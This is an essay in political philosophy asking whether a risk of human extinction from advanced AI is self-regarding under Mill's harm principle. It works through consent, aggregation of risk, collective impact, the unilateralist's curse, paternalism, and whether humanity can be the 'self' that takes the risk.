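# Whether the risk of human extinction is self-regarding in Mill's sense

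## What did Mill mean by self-regarding conduct?

In the political philosophy of John Stuart Mill (1806–1873), self-regarding conduct directly affects only the person who engages in it. Mill held that society may not force a competent adult to give up such conduct, however foolish or dangerous it is. He was thinking of drinking, gambling, unpopular worship and odd ways of living. He had no reason to ask whether the same protection could cover a risk of human extinction, but people now have one because of advanced artificial intelligence (AI).

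Suppose a woman believes that advanced AI could end most disease and poverty but also has a 5% chance of killing everyone, and she says she would take that risk for the benefits. She sounds like a mountaineer accepting the danger of a hard climb, which most people would agree is the mountaineer's own business. Whether the risk of extinction is hers to take in the same way depends on where Mill drew the line between self-regarding conduct and conduct that concerns others. His readers have disagreed about that for a century and a half.

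### Mill's text

In *On Liberty* (1859), Mill states "one very simple principle": society may exercise power over an adult against his will only "to prevent harm to others". Benefit to his own body or character is not a sufficient reason. Later writers call this the harm principle. The power it limits includes legal penalties and the pressure of public opinion, which Mill feared at least as much, but not argument. Other people may warn a drinker, plead with him, think him a fool and avoid his company, but they may not compel him.

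Mill then marks out the area of life that belongs to the individual. It includes conduct that affects only the agent, such as drinking alone. It also includes conduct that affects other people, but only with their "free, voluntary, and undeceived consent and participation", such as a boxing match that both fighters agree to. On this account, consent is valid when it meets these conditions and the person giving it is competent. A boxer does not validly consent to fight an opponent who has secretly hidden a weight in his own glove.

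Mill knew that hardly anything a person does literally affects "only himself", so he explained that he meant "directly, and in the first instance", since whatever happens to one person may reach others through him. When a man ruins his health, for example, his children suffer as a result of the harm he has done to himself. Mill's qualification sets aside this indirect harm, but not harm that reaches others independently of what the man does to himself.

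The principle applies only to people "in the maturity of their faculties". Others may protect children against their own actions, and the same goes for someone delirious. (Mill also excluded what he called "backward states of society", a colonial exception that has nothing to offer a question about humanity as a whole.)

The passage most relevant to risk is in Chapter IV, where Mill writes that nobody deserves punishment simply for being drunk, but a soldier or a policeman deserves it for being drunk on duty. More generally, he says, wherever there is "a definite damage, or a definite risk of damage", to an individual or to the public, the case leaves "the province of liberty" and falls under morality or law. A definite risk is therefore enough, even if no harm has happened yet. *Place of the Liberty of Thought and Discussion in On Liberty* goes further and treats definite damage, or a definite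 risk of it, to someone's interests as Mill's definition of harm.

Mill does not say how probable a harm must be before the risk of it is "definite". He does contrast such risk with the "merely contingent" injury that society suffers when someone is less useful than he might have been, but breaks no specific duty and does no perceptible hurt to "any assignable individual except himself". He thinks society can bear that inconvenience for the sake of freedom. The contrast suggests that he cared less about percentages than about whether identifiable people are in real danger. Anyone who takes the 5% figure at face value has granted that the danger is real, and the people at risk include everyone now alive.

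Mill defends the rule on the grounds that the individual has more at stake in his own life than anyone else has, and knows it better. He thinks a majority that overrules someone for his own good is as likely to be wrong as right, because it is judging another person's welfare. He trusts the majority rather more when it judges how a person's conduct will affect the majority itself. In personal concerns, he says, "the decision ought to rest with those who are to abide the consequences". The solitary drinker bears the consequences of his own decision, whereas the woman with her 5% makes a decision alone whose consequences everybody would bear.

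### Does any act affect only the agent?

In *Liberty, Equality, Fraternity*, James Fitzjames Stephen, a barrister who later became a judge, rejected Mill's distinction between self-regarding acts and acts that concern others. The work ran in the *Pall Mall Gazette* from November 1872 to January 1873 and came out as a book that March, according to Liberty Fund's *Stephen's Critique of Mill's Idea of Liberty* (1993). The philosopher Ben Saunders, in *Reformulating Mill's Harm Principle* (2016), quotes the best-known passage from the second edition, where Stephen likens Mill's distinction to one between "acts which happen in time and acts which happen in space" and calls it "altogether fallacious and unfounded". Every act happens in both time and space. Stephen thought that every act that concerns oneself likewise concerns others, and that no act is therefore purely self-regarding.

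Mill anticipated a similar objection and conceded its factual claim that harm to oneself may seriously affect one's family and, to a lesser degree, society. His answer in *On Liberty* was to ask whether the conduct breached a duty to others. If a man squanders money he owes, society may punish him for failing his creditors, but not for squandering the money. He would be just as guilty if he had put their money into the most prudent investment.

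That works for debts but less well for distress, which can follow from an act at once and without any breach of duty. C. L. Ten, in the Victorian Web's *The Traditional Interpretation*, borrows Robert Paul Wolff's example of a devout Calvinist to whom the mere presence of a Catholic in the neighbourhood may be as painful as a blow or a theft. If that pain counts, the only self-regarding acts left are trivial ones that nobody ever wanted to suppress, and a majority may forbid whatever disgusts it. Mill plainly rejected that result. He condemns a ban on pork in a country whose Muslim majority is sincerely revolted by it, because the public has no business with personal tastes.

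J. C. Rees proposed a solution in his 1960 article "A Re-Reading of Mill on Liberty". He argued that conduct can affect a person without affecting that person's interests. Whether someone is affected is a matter of fact, and a sensitive enough person may be affected by almost anything. Whether his interests have suffered depends partly on standards about what matters, and Mill links the relevant interests to those that "ought to be considered as rights". The Calvinist is upset, but he has lost nothing that he could claim as an interest.

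Rees took people's interests to depend on social recognition. Ten objects, following Richard Wollheim, that this lets the majority decide how far liberty extends, when Mill wrote to restrain the majority. Ted Honderich tried to repair the account by using the principle of utility to determine what people's interests ought to be. But then the harm principle cannot be stated without the principle of utility, and Mill might as well have appealed to utility directly. Ten also doubts that the text supports Rees, because Mill uses "affects", "concerns" and "interests" interchangeably and even allows society an "indirect interest" in self-regarding conduct. Ten instead distinguishes self-regarding from other-regarding conduct by whether its effects on others are indirect or direct, and he counts an effect as indirect if people suffer it only because they dislike or condemn the act. Saunders keeps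 Rees's appeal to interests but drops the requirement of social recognition, for which he sees no reason.

This dispute makes very little difference to whether a risk of extinction is self-regarding. The hard cases involve disgust, bad example and lost services, but an act that kills a bystander affects him directly and sets back his interests on every one of these readings. The woman in the example would also gain nothing if Stephen were right that no act is self-regarding, because hers would not be either.

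### Whether consent does the real work

Saunders thinks the whole debate has focused on the wrong distinction. Commentators usually oppose self-regarding acts to "other-regarding" ones, but the second term is not Mill's, and the two categories do not divide conduct cleanly. If a self-regarding act affects the agent's interests and an other-regarding act affects other people's, many acts are both, and scratching one's nose is neither. Adding "only" to both definitions means that acts affecting both the agent and others fit neither. Adding "primarily" sorts the acts neatly but gives the wrong answers, since society could not then stop an act that seriously injured others if it affected the agent even more. Saunders therefore contrasts self-regarding conduct with non-self-regarding conduct, which directly affects others, whether or not it also affects the agent.

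Mill's harm principle also protects a good deal of conduct that is not self-regarding, namely conduct that affects others only with their consent. Saunders's example is a homosexual relationship. Each partner's conduct affects the other, but the principle protects it because both have consented to any harm that may follow. So even if Stephen were right that no important act is self-regarding, the principle would still protect consensual conduct.

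Some self-regarding conduct is not protected from interference. The clearest case is the unsafe bridge in the last chapter of *On Liberty*. An officer sees a man about to cross a bridge known to be unsafe, and there is no time to warn him. Only the man is in danger, but Mill says the officer may seize him and turn him back "without any real infringement of his liberty", because liberty consists in doing what one desires, and the man does not desire to fall into the river.

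Mill immediately adds the restriction that when there is a danger of harm but no certainty, only the person himself can judge whether his motive justifies the risk. Unless he is a child, delirious, or too agitated to think, others should warn him and then leave him alone.

Saunders explains both halves through consent. The first man has not consented to the danger because he does not know about it. If he learns of it and still wants to cross, he has consented. On this view, the officer may hold him only long enough to warn him. Mill's own wording differs slightly, since he permits force when the danger is certain and time is short, but mentions only a warning when harm is merely possible. Saunders treats Mill's refusal to enforce slavery contracts as another case in which the agent cannot consent to the harm. He then sorts conduct into four groups.

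| | Those who would be harmed consent | Those who would be harmed do not consent |
|---|---|---|
| **Self-regarding** | A man crosses a bridge that he knows to be dangerous: protected | A man crosses without knowing of the danger: not protected |
| **Non-self-regarding** | Two adults enter a relationship that may harm either of them: protected | One person injures another against his will: not protected |

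Both protected groups are in the same column, so consent sets the boundary of liberty. The rows differ only in whose consent is necessary. According to Saunders, Mill should have said that the only justification for interfering with someone's liberty is to prevent non-consensual harm, whoever suffers it.

Saunders admits that his formulation is not what Mill wrote, but argues that it fits Mill's examples better than Mill's own official statement does. He cites the essay on Bentham, where Mill defends writers who overstate a truth in one sentence and correct it in the next. It may also sound strange to speak of consenting to one's own acts, which Joel Feinberg regarded as a metaphor. Saunders replies that it sounds strange only because people normally take it for granted that an agent accepts the consequences he foresees. The rule may also seem to protect too much conduct, since the law usually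 forbids maiming even where the victim agrees. But Mill's original wording has the same consequence, and in practice agreement to be maimed is often so suspect that the state may be justified in banning the act entirely.

Jonathan Riley (2024) keeps the older term. In *Resolving Mill's Absolutism Problem*, he defines self-regarding conduct as conduct that does not directly cause any non-consensual harm to others, which combines Mill's two parts into one. He also takes the protection to be absolute for competent people in civil society, whereas Saunders thinks Mill exaggerated for effect. Still, neither would protect conduct that forces a danger on unwilling neighbours.

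Saunders adds to Mill's three adjectives that consent should be informed, meaning that a person should have, or be able to get, the information that a reasonable and prudent decision-maker would want. He treats competence as a matter of degree, so a fourteen-year-old can decide what to eat but perhaps not much that is more important. Society can accept a loose standard of proof for consent where the possible harm is small or unlikely, but it should ask for better evidence that people have agreed where the risk is greater, and extinction probably calls for evidence at least as good as any other case does.

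Saunders leaves open two questions that bear on the 5% risk. The first is whether society may interfere only with non-consensual harm (the narrow version of his principle) or with any non-consensual effect on people's interests, including benefits (the wide version). The second is whether one person may do something that both harms and benefits another if the other is better off overall. The woman in the example may sincerely believe that everyone comes out ahead, because 95% of the time they would get the cures and the wealth. On the wide version that is no defence, since a person may turn down even a good bargain. On the narrow version she would have to show that an expected gain cancels a risk of death for someone who never agreed to the exchange. Saunders notes only that some harm remains even where a greater benefit outweighs it.

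### What turns on the classification

Paternalism is interfering with someone against their will for their own good, and Mill forbids it when the person is a competent adult who knows what he is doing. Stopping someone from endangering unwilling people is not paternalism, even when it looks the same to an observer.

In the bridge example, a woman who knows that the planks are rotten and decides to walk across anyway may be warned but not stopped, because the judgement is hers. If she instead drives a coach across with passengers who have not agreed to the crossing, an officer may stop her to protect them, and her own willingness to drown has no bearing on his reason. If the 5% risk resembles the walk, the only reason to stop someone from taking it is paternalistic, but if it resembles the coach, there is also the one reason Mill accepts, which is to prevent harm to others.

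Saunders notes that Mill's principle governs the reasons people may give for interference and does not list acts to stop. The state may therefore restrict a willing person's freedom to protect others, rather than for that person's own good. For example, if nobody can reliably tell who consents to a harm and who does not, the state may have to forbid the act to everyone.

Mill explicitly denies that harm to others always justifies interference. A candidate who wins a competitive examination causes the losers disappointment and loss, but society rightly leaves him alone. In a later paper, *J. S. Mill on Harm Prevention*, Saunders reads the example to mean that harm, or a risk of it, is necessary for interference but not sufficient. Once a case falls outside the province of liberty, it is open to discussion whether interference would do more good than harm. Mill notes that people sometimes behave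 better when left to their own discretion, and that trying to control them may produce greater evils than it prevents. He also holds that a person can harm others by inaction, so those who would forbid an act may themselves be responsible for harm.

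## If I accept a risk that everyone shares, whom does my choice affect?

The driver who takes a coach over the rotten bridge endangers passengers who never agreed to cross. Anyone who takes a risk of human extinction seems to do the same to the rest of humanity. The aggregation argument sets out why:

1. A risk of extinction has one probability for everyone. If it is 5% for the woman who accepts it, it is also 5% for the neighbour who refuses it.
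2. Nobody can take such a risk for herself alone. To take it at all is to keep it in place for everyone else.
3. Some of those other people have not consented.
4. Taking the risk is therefore non-self-regarding, and Mill's protection for consensual conduct does not cover it either.

The claim about a single probability follows almost from the meaning of "extinction". A flood can drown the people in a valley and spare those on the hill, but humanity is extinct only if nobody survives. Strictly, the probability is the same only for people who are alive when the disaster comes, since a man of ninety is less likely than a child to live until then. The claim about consent is also hard to deny, since it is true if even one person objects or is too young to consent. Whether a majority could consent on everyone's behalf is a separate question about group consent.

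The weak point is the second step, because "taking a risk" can mean several different things.

### Accepting, contributing and deciding

A mountaineer who decides a climb is worth the danger creates the risk himself by climbing. With extinction, a person can be willing to bear the risk without doing anything to create it. The woman who would take a 5% chance of death for the sake of the cures exposes nobody by being willing, because the probability would be the same if she changed her mind.

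Telling people about her view makes little difference. Mill protects opinions more than conduct, and he withdraws that protection only when the words directly incite harm. In his example, a newspaper may print the opinion that corn dealers starve the poor, but an agitator may not shout it to an angry mob outside a dealer's house. Telling friends over dinner that a 5% risk is worth taking doesn't incite anyone to do harm.

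Other people do more than accept the risk. An engineer who works on superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field) may make it arrive slightly sooner or with slightly less testing. An investor, or a customer whose subscription helps pay for the next system, may have the same effect. Whoever decides to build the system, perhaps the head of a company or a government, exposes everyone to whatever risk it carries.

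Some invented figures show how much these acts differ. Suppose that 8.2 billion people are alive, the decision to build creates a 1% risk of extinction, and one contributor adds 0.001 percentage points to that risk.

| | Added risk of extinction | Expected deaths | The agent's own share |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Accepting the risk** | None | None | None |
| **Contributing to it** | 0.001 percentage points | 82,000 | 1/100,000 of a death |
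| **Deciding to build** | 1 percentage point | 82 million | 1/100 of a death |

"Expected deaths" are an average over the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The decision has a 99% chance of killing no one and a 1% chance of killing all 8.2 billion people, so the expected deaths are 82 million. Neither outcome would kill exactly that number.

The aggregation argument therefore fails against someone who merely accepts the risk, and she is free to keep accepting it. The argument applies to anyone who decides to build, because that decision imposes the risk on people who refuse it. It is less clear whether it applies to contributors, since they can say that they add almost nothing to the risk.

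### "But the developers would die too"

People who build AI sometimes point out that they and their children are in as much danger as everyone else. This is true, and it distinguishes them from a factory owner who poisons a river and drinks bottled water. It may seem to make them more like the mountaineer.

A minibus driver with eight passengers overtakes on a blind bend to save ten minutes, while the passengers shout at him to stop. He is in as much danger as they are, and if the bus hits a lorry he will probably die first. His presence in the front seat is good evidence that he does not want to crash and believes the road is clear, but it is no evidence that the passengers have agreed. If he told them that he was risking his own life too, they would be right to reply that he could take that risk alone in his own car.

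The danger to the driver does not make his overtaking self-regarding, because it directly affects the passengers as well. The developers' decision to build would fail even the more lenient test that Saunders rejects, on which an act is self-regarding if it primarily affects the agent. The person who makes that decision bears a hundredth of an expected death, and other people bear the remaining 82 million or so.

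Sharing the danger gives developers a reason to be careful, just as the driver has a stronger motive to watch the road than someone steering the bus by remote control. But if he weighs only his own life against the ten minutes, he counts one life out of nine, and a developer who weighs only her own survival counts one out of 8.2 billion. Developers' rewards may also differ from other people's. The driver has an appointment to keep that his passengers may not share. A founder who succeeds may become rich and famous, so she might be attracted to a gamble that a farmer with the same chance of dying would turn down.

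Sharing a danger also does not protect anyone from an honest mistake. If the driver believes that nothing is coming round the bend, his fear of death will not make him slow down.

### Contributions that seem too small to count

Shelly Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, starts with a case that moral philosophers find easy. A factory owner releases poisonous waste into a stream, and a girl in the village below drinks the water and dies. The owner's act killed the girl, but if a company of thousands built a system that killed everyone, one engineer's work there might have made no difference to the result.

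Derek Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, argued that people reason badly about such cases and listed five "mistakes in moral mathematics". One is ignoring very small chances when the stakes are very large. In his example, a one-in-a-million chance of killing one person may not deserve any thought, but a nuclear engineer ought to think about the same chance of killing a million people. The engineer has even more reason to do so if there are many reactors with many parts, and each part has a one-in-a-million chance per day of causing a catastrophe. Engineers who ignored every chance of that size would cause a catastrophe fairly soon.

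The AI engineer meets both of Parfit's conditions, since everyone is at risk and many others add to the risk too. In the invented figures, a thousand contributors who each add 0.001 percentage points account for the whole 1%. If each of them may ignore her own contribution, nobody has to consider the 1% chance that everyone dies.

Several decision theories hold that people should ignore possibilities that are improbable enough, which solves some stubborn problems, as *Deontological decision theory* (Barrington, 2022) explains. For example, someone who believes that it is always wrong to kill an innocent person could hardly drive to work if every chance of doing so counted. The difficulty is deciding whose risk to measure against the threshold. One engineer's 1 in 100,000 might fall below it, but the 1% risk from the project she and her colleagues are working on surely would not. If the threshold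 applies to each person separately, a thousand people could together impose that 1% risk without any of them breaking the rule, so the rule would offer little protection.

In Parfit's most famous case, a thousand torturers each press a button that very slightly turns up the current on each of a thousand victims. No victim can feel the difference any one torturer makes, but together they cause severe pain. Parfit concludes that each of them acts wrongly. Shrader-Frechette (1987) agrees that people ought not to ignore effects too small to notice, but finds Parfit's three main arguments for the conclusion "highly questionable". It is reasonable to doubt that a pain can get worse when the person in pain cannot tell.

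That doubt does not help the AI engineer, because she adds a small chance of a harm that everyone would notice. Parfit treats this as the easier case. He allows that a benefit nobody can perceive might plausibly not be a benefit, but he does not find it at all plausible that a very small chance is not a chance.

In a rough draft, *What We Together Do*, Parfit (1988) suggests correcting for the feeling that thinly spread harm does not matter by imagining that each agent's share of the harm falls on a separate victim or group, while the total stays the same. In the AI example, each of the thousand contributors would expose a separate group of 8.2 million people, roughly the population of New York City, to a 1% chance of death. Everyone would still face a 1% risk, and each contributor would still be responsible for 82,000 expected deaths, which few people would call negligible if they all fell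 on New York.

### "If I resign, someone else will do it"

A better defence is that the contributor adds nothing to the risk, because if she resigns, the company will hire someone equally good within a month.

Parfit's own arithmetic seems to help the engineer. In his example, four people standing on a platform can raise a lift and save a hundred trapped miners, and a fifth person joins them. An equal division of the credit gives the fifth person twenty lives, but Parfit says she has saved nobody, because the other four would have managed without her. If she could have saved ten other people elsewhere, she should have gone to them. Her choice should be judged by how things would have turned out if she had acted differently. By the same reasoning, the engineer is responsible for 82,000 expected deaths only if the risk would have been lower without her.

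In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit tried to block the defence that one's own act made no difference. He described two gunmen who shoot a man at the same moment, when either bullet alone would have killed him. Neither gunman made any difference, yet it is absurd to say that neither did wrong. He argued that the gunmen acted wrongly because they killed the man together.

By 1988 he had changed his mind. In the later draft he wrote that he no longer needed to appeal to what groups do together, because it is enough to ask what each person should do given what she has reason to believe. If there is even a slight chance that enough other people will hold back, and she loses nothing by holding back, then she should do so too, since it cannot make matters worse and might help. Gunmen who agree on the shooting in advance have no excuse either, since each makes it more likely that the other will fire.

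This only partly answers the engineer. Resigning would cost her a salary, and Parfit admits that a pointless sacrifice changes the case. But she is rarely certain that hers would be pointless. Her replacement may be slower or less able, and by staying she may reassure colleagues who were thinking of leaving. Her defence is an empirical claim about hiring that will be true of only some people.

Julia Nefsky (2023), in *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*, describes "the problem of collective impact", which arises when enough people could prevent a serious harm by choosing a certain way, but no single choice seems to make a difference. She thinks that an act can help to bring about a result without making a difference to it. In the blog series *Featured Philosop-her* (2016), she describes a Clinton voter who is almost sure that her vote will not change the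 outcome but still sees it as real progress towards a win. According to the summary in *What Is the Point of Helping?*, such an act helps because it makes a causal contribution that is not superfluous. On that view, an engineer could help to create the danger even if her absence would not have prevented it. This is less clear if someone else is ready to take her place, because her contribution then looks superfluous.

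Whoever makes the final decision can use none of these defences unless a rival is about to build the same thing. Even then, the act is not self-regarding. If the engineer or the company really changes nothing, that is a reason to think stopping them would do no good, but the system still endangers other people.

One worry is that the argument proves too much, because almost anything a person does might change the risk of extinction by a tiny amount. A holidaymaker could carry home a new virus, for example. With 8.2 billion people alive, an act that raised the risk by one in 8.2 billion would cause one expected death. This calculation would then support Stephen's claim that no act is purely self-regarding.

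Mill's requirement that a risk be "definite" helps to limit this. The holidaymaker has no evidence that his flight makes extinction more likely rather than less, whereas an engineer may believe that the company system she works on has a 1% chance of killing everyone. The customer who pays for a subscription is probably a borderline case. A risk to others permits society to consider interfering but does not require it to interfere, so a government could sensibly ignore the customer, leave most engineers alone and regulate the company that decides what to build.

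### When any one of twenty can go ahead

So far we have assumed that one person makes the decision. If several companies or governments could each build superintelligence, the risk depends on whichever of them is most willing to go ahead.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine twenty nations that could each cool the planet by spraying sulphate particles into the atmosphere. Nineteen decide against it. One thinks the benefits outweigh the costs and goes ahead, cooling the whole world. All twenty may want what is best for everyone, but each makes its own estimate of the benefits, some estimates are too high, and the nation with the highest one determines the outcome for all. They named this the unilateralist's curse, after the "winner's curse" at auctions, where the winning bidder is often the one who has most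 overestimated what the item is worth.

If an initiative is harmful, and each of N actors independently has a probability p of wrongly judging it worthwhile, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − (1 − p)^N. For example, if twenty actors could build an unsafe superintelligence and each has a 5% chance of wrongly judging it safe, the chance that all twenty hold back is 0.95^20, or about 36%. The chance that at least one builds it is therefore about 64%.

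The figure assumes that the developers' mistakes are independent. If all twenty relied on the same flawed safety test, they would be right or wrong together, and the chance would stay at 5%. Real developers read many of the same papers and hire one another's staff, so the true chance is probably somewhere between 5% and that figure. The model also leaves out greed and rivalry, which would increase the risk.

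Whether a risk is shared matters to Mill's view that people should judge their own risks because they will live with the results. If twenty people each decide whether to cross a doubtful bridge, the one who is too optimistic falls into the river, and the other nineteen are still safe on the bank. If the risk is human extinction, his mistake kills them too, along with everyone who had no part in the decision.

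An actor who understands the curse can correct for it by asking, before she goes ahead, what the project is likely to be worth given that everyone else who could have done it has declined. In an example from Bostrom and colleagues, a project's true value and the errors in people's estimates each follow a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation of one. A lone actor should go ahead if her estimate is above zero. If there are two actors, each should go ahead only if her estimate is above 0.54, and if there are four, only if it is above 1. A LessWrong post, *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, likewise disputes the common belief that the curse affects all agents as such. But the correction works only if the most optimistic developer suspects that she is the most optimistic, and Bostrom and his colleagues doubt that people can usually reason this way.

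"The Unilateralist's Curse" proposes a "principle of conformity", under which people should make themselves less likely to act alone, for instance by deferring to laws or to a vote. The paper acknowledges that a vote among those able to act may not be enough. If two out of three capable actors are in favour and nearly all of the millions of people affected are against, it might seem morally better to count the votes of the millions. The opposite bias arises when any single member can block a proposal, as each of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council can. The most pessimistic estimate then prevails, and good projects fail. Any account of what humanity's consent would require must address this bias.

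History is the main evidence against the principle. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret record of the hopeless American position in Vietnam, when most colleagues with the same access presumably thought he should not. Many reformers and scientists also acted against the prevailing view. Bostrom and his colleagues concede that their principle might not have improved the historical record, and a reply called *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* uses that concession against them. Bostrom and his colleagues answer that people may remember successes better than failures, and that past societies may have been so deferential that a little extra boldness did them good.

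This evidence is much weaker for extinction. People can look back on mavericks' leaks and inventions because somebody survived them all. The record cannot include a case in which a maverick killed everyone, so we can learn little from it about how often mavericks would be wrong about that kind of risk.

### Is it paternalism to prevent the risk?

Suppose a government bans a company from building superintelligence, and the woman who would accept the 5% risk complains that the state is protecting her against her will. If she is right, Mill has an objection to the ban even though building the system is not self-regarding. Saunders notes that Mill presumably did not want to allow paternalism towards either the solitary drinker or people whose conduct affects others.

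Kalle Grill (2018) describes two relevant cases in *Paternalism by and towards Groups*. In one, three people are each about to punch one of the others: A is going for B, who is going for C, who is going for A. A fourth person separates them, so each loses the chance to throw a punch but also avoids receiving one. Grill thinks the peacemaker has not interfered with them for their own good, though it may look that way. A benefits because C was held back, not because A was. The peacemaker protects each of them by restraining someone else, as the police do whenever they stop an assault.

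In the other case, two supporters of rival sports clubs want to fight each other. They enjoy the thrill and the status, and take pride in risking injury for their team. Grill says that separating them for their own good is paternalism, because each of them wants the fight, partly for its danger.

For Grill, the difference depends on whether a person wants the risk itself or wants something else and tolerates the risk to get it. It does not depend on how many people are fighting or on whether they object to the interruption. The three punchers might object too, if they would rather give a punch than avoid one.

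By that test, the woman in the example belongs with the punchers. She wants the cures and would be delighted to have them without the risk of extinction, and the danger comes mainly from what other people do. Two rival developers resemble the punchers even more closely if each dislikes the danger from the other's system but would rather put up with it than stop building. A treaty that stopped both would protect each by restraining the other.

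Grill's example of throwing a punch does not exactly match the developer's case, because Grill assumes that the punch does not hurt the person who throws it, while a developer's own system could kill her too. A government that stopped her for her own sake would be acting paternalistically, but it does not need that reason when it could stop her for the sake of everyone else.

The woman can still say that the ban interferes with her by keeping her from buying something she wants. Mill agrees that a ban on selling a product can restrict the buyer's liberty, and Grill quotes him on the point. But a restriction is not paternalistic if its purpose is to protect other people. In Grill's example, someone removes the sleeping pills from a shared home to protect a suicidal resident, and another resident, who sometimes has trouble sleeping, has to do without them. The second resident has a real complaint,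 and Grill counts her loss as a drawback, but nobody has treated her paternalistically. The people who would lose the benefits of AI have the same kind of complaint, and it is more serious if some of them would die without those benefits.

Some people do resemble the brawlers. Someone might believe that humanity ought to stake everything on one great leap, and that a safe leap would be worth less because it would take no courage. Grill also mentions people so committed to self-reliance that they want no one to protect them, even from an attacker. He thinks interfering with them for their own good is paternalism, and a person who felt that way about AI could fairly call a ban paternalistic if it were designed to save him from himself.

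But the brawlers endanger only each other. If they started swinging chains in a crowded railway carriage, a guard could stop them to protect the other passengers, without considering whether the fight was good for the brawlers. Grill thinks it best to ask separately for each person whether an interference is paternalistic, since one measure may be paternalistic towards some people and not others. A speed limit, for example, protects pedestrians who never drive and does not interfere with them, so it cannot be paternalistic towards them even if they oppose it. Most people will never build an AI system, and a rule against building a dangerous one would protect them in much the same way.

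## Can humanity as a whole be the "self" that takes the risk?

A developer's decision to build is not self-regarding, because it endangers other people. A defender of the gamble could object to counting people one at a time. If six friends agree to sail their boat through a storm, only they will drown if the boat sinks, and the people on the shore have no right to stop them. If all of humanity were in the boat, there would be nobody on the shore. On this view, the species is the "self", and a risk of extinction is self-regarding.

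Mill gives this view some support. In the last chapter of *On Liberty*, he writes that a person's liberty in his own affairs "implies a corresponding liberty in any number of individuals" to settle by mutual agreement what concerns them jointly and nobody else. He sets no upper limit on the number. In Chapter I, he also lists among the basic liberties the freedom of adults to unite for any purpose that does not harm others, as long as nobody has forced or deceived them.

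The six friends also seem to be doing one thing together, rather than six separate things. Saunders discusses Athanassoulis's (2002) suggestion that consensual acts can be self-regarding in a wider sense, and connects it with Margaret Gilbert's work on acting together. When a woman cuts her husband's hair at his request, the haircut may be something they do together, not just something she does to him. Saunders also imagines a man who wants to die, cannot bring himself to do it, and manipulates someone else into killing him. People might still call his death suicide. If this means that the man acted through his killer, perhaps humanity can act through its AI developers in the same way.

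Saunders accepts that some consensual acts are like this, but he doubts that all of them are, because taking part in something differs from passively letting another person do it to you. One could call acts with passive consent "self-regarding" too, but the term would then mean only "protected" and could not explain why an act deserves protection. The distinction makes little difference for Saunders, because consent protects the act in either case. It matters more for AI, where many people, such as farmers who have never heard of superintelligence, have neither taken part in what a distant laboratory does nor consented to it.

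### What Mill meant by mutual agreement

Mill says that joint liberty raises no difficulty as long as "the will of all the persons implicated remains unaltered". If one of the six friends refuses to sail, the other five can go without him, and the danger is then only to the five who agreed to it. A risk of human extinction falls on everyone, so those who accept it cannot leave out those who refuse.

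Mill also expects people to change their minds. He thinks they should generally keep their agreements, but must be able to release one another from those that concern no third party. Outside money matters, he doubts that any agreement should leave people with no way of backing out. A crew that changes its mind at the harbour mouth can turn round, but people who agreed to build a superintelligence might be unable to turn it off. Those who changed their minds would then be in the same position as those who had always refused.

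A defender of the species view may reply that democracies often act without everyone's agreement, and we still say that a nation governs itself. Mill discusses this idea at the start of *On Liberty*. Earlier reformers had believed that once the people could elect and dismiss their rulers, the government's power would be the nation's own, and a nation needs no protection against its own will. Mill thought that experience of democratic government had proved them wrong. The people who exercise power are not always those subject to it, so "self-government" is "not the government of each by himself, but of each by all the rest". He adds that "the will of the people" means in practice the will of the largest or most active part of them. With AI, the most active part might be a few thousand employees of a handful of companies.

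The species view would also excuse too much if it applied generally. If the whole species is the self, even murder is self-regarding, since murderer and victim both belong to it. By the same reasoning, a father who beat his son could say that the family had harmed only itself, and a state that persecuted a minority could say the same of the nation. Mill complains that people talk as if a man's children were "literally, and not metaphorically, a part of himself". He says that nobody should be free to do as he likes in acting for another on the pretext that the other's affairs are his own.

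The defender can avoid that result by limiting the view to dangers that threaten everybody at once. A murderer does not share his victim's danger, whereas developers would die in an extinction along with everyone else. But the limited view gives the defender no argument against a ban on building. If humanity is a single self, the governments that impose the ban are part of it too, and humanity is restraining itself, like a man who locks up his own whisky. Grill accepts that a group might itself be a target of paternalism, though he sets the possibility aside. For a ban to be paternalism towards humanity, someone outside humanity would have to impose it. Mill's principle protects the individual against society, and there is no wider society outside humanity for it to be protected against.

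### Bearing a risk and taking it

An expedition ship carries a leader and a crew of ten. It can sail through a strait full of ice or take a route around it that is three weeks longer. The leader and five of the crew want to try the strait, and the other five think that would be madness. The leader orders the ship through, and a newspaper at home reports that the expedition has decided to take the risk.

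All eleven people on board bear the risk, because any of them may drown. Only six chose it, and they imposed it on the other five. The newspaper's sentence is natural, but it hides this difference by using "the expedition" for both the eleven people in danger and the six who decided.

Humanity bears the risk of extinction, because every living person bears it. Saying that humanity is taking the risk sounds similar, but it also implies that humanity made a choice. People often talk this way about achievements. They say that humanity walked on the Moon, though only twelve men have done it, and this is harmless because nobody loses anything by sharing the credit. But someone who shares the blame for a gamble she opposed loses her grounds for complaint against the people who chose it.

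One might object that the five sailors signed on knowing that the leader would choose the route. On many expeditions, a sailor who joins may indeed accept the leader's authority, even over decisions he will dislike. But people are born into humanity without agreeing to join, and they have never appointed a leader to decide for them.

Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, criticise scholars of existential risk for often speaking of humanity as a whole when the field's most influential definitions reflect the values of a small group. Nick Bostrom's original definition counts a permanent failure to reach technological maturity as an existential catastrophe, so a future in which people live sustainably and fairly for a billion years without major new technology would be in the same category as extinction in a nuclear war. Cremer and Kemp doubt that most people would agree, but they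 admit that surveys of what the public wants from the far future are scarce, so they cannot say how unusual the definition is. Still, people who disagree about what would count as success for humanity are unlikely to accept the same danger to achieve it.

Suppose humanity had an impartial decision-maker who cared equally about everyone and wanted only the best total result. John Rawls objected to this kind of reasoning in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He argued that utilitarianism extends the way one person sensibly chooses for himself to a whole society, and so fails to take seriously the distinction between persons. A man may put up with an hour at the dentist for ten years without toothache because he gets both the pain and the benefit. If the benefit goes to someone else, the person who bears the pain is not compensated.

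A hypothetical new cure shows how this bears on AI. A man of eighty with a failing heart can expect one more year of life, and the cure would give him eleven instead. A healthy girl of ten can expect seventy more years with or without it. The cure carries a 5% chance that both of them die at once. On average, the man gains about nine and a half years (0.95 × 11 − 1) and the girl loses three and a half (0.05 × 70). The total rises by about six years, so a single person who was going to live both lives would accept the risk. But the girl only loses, because she will not live the man's extra years.

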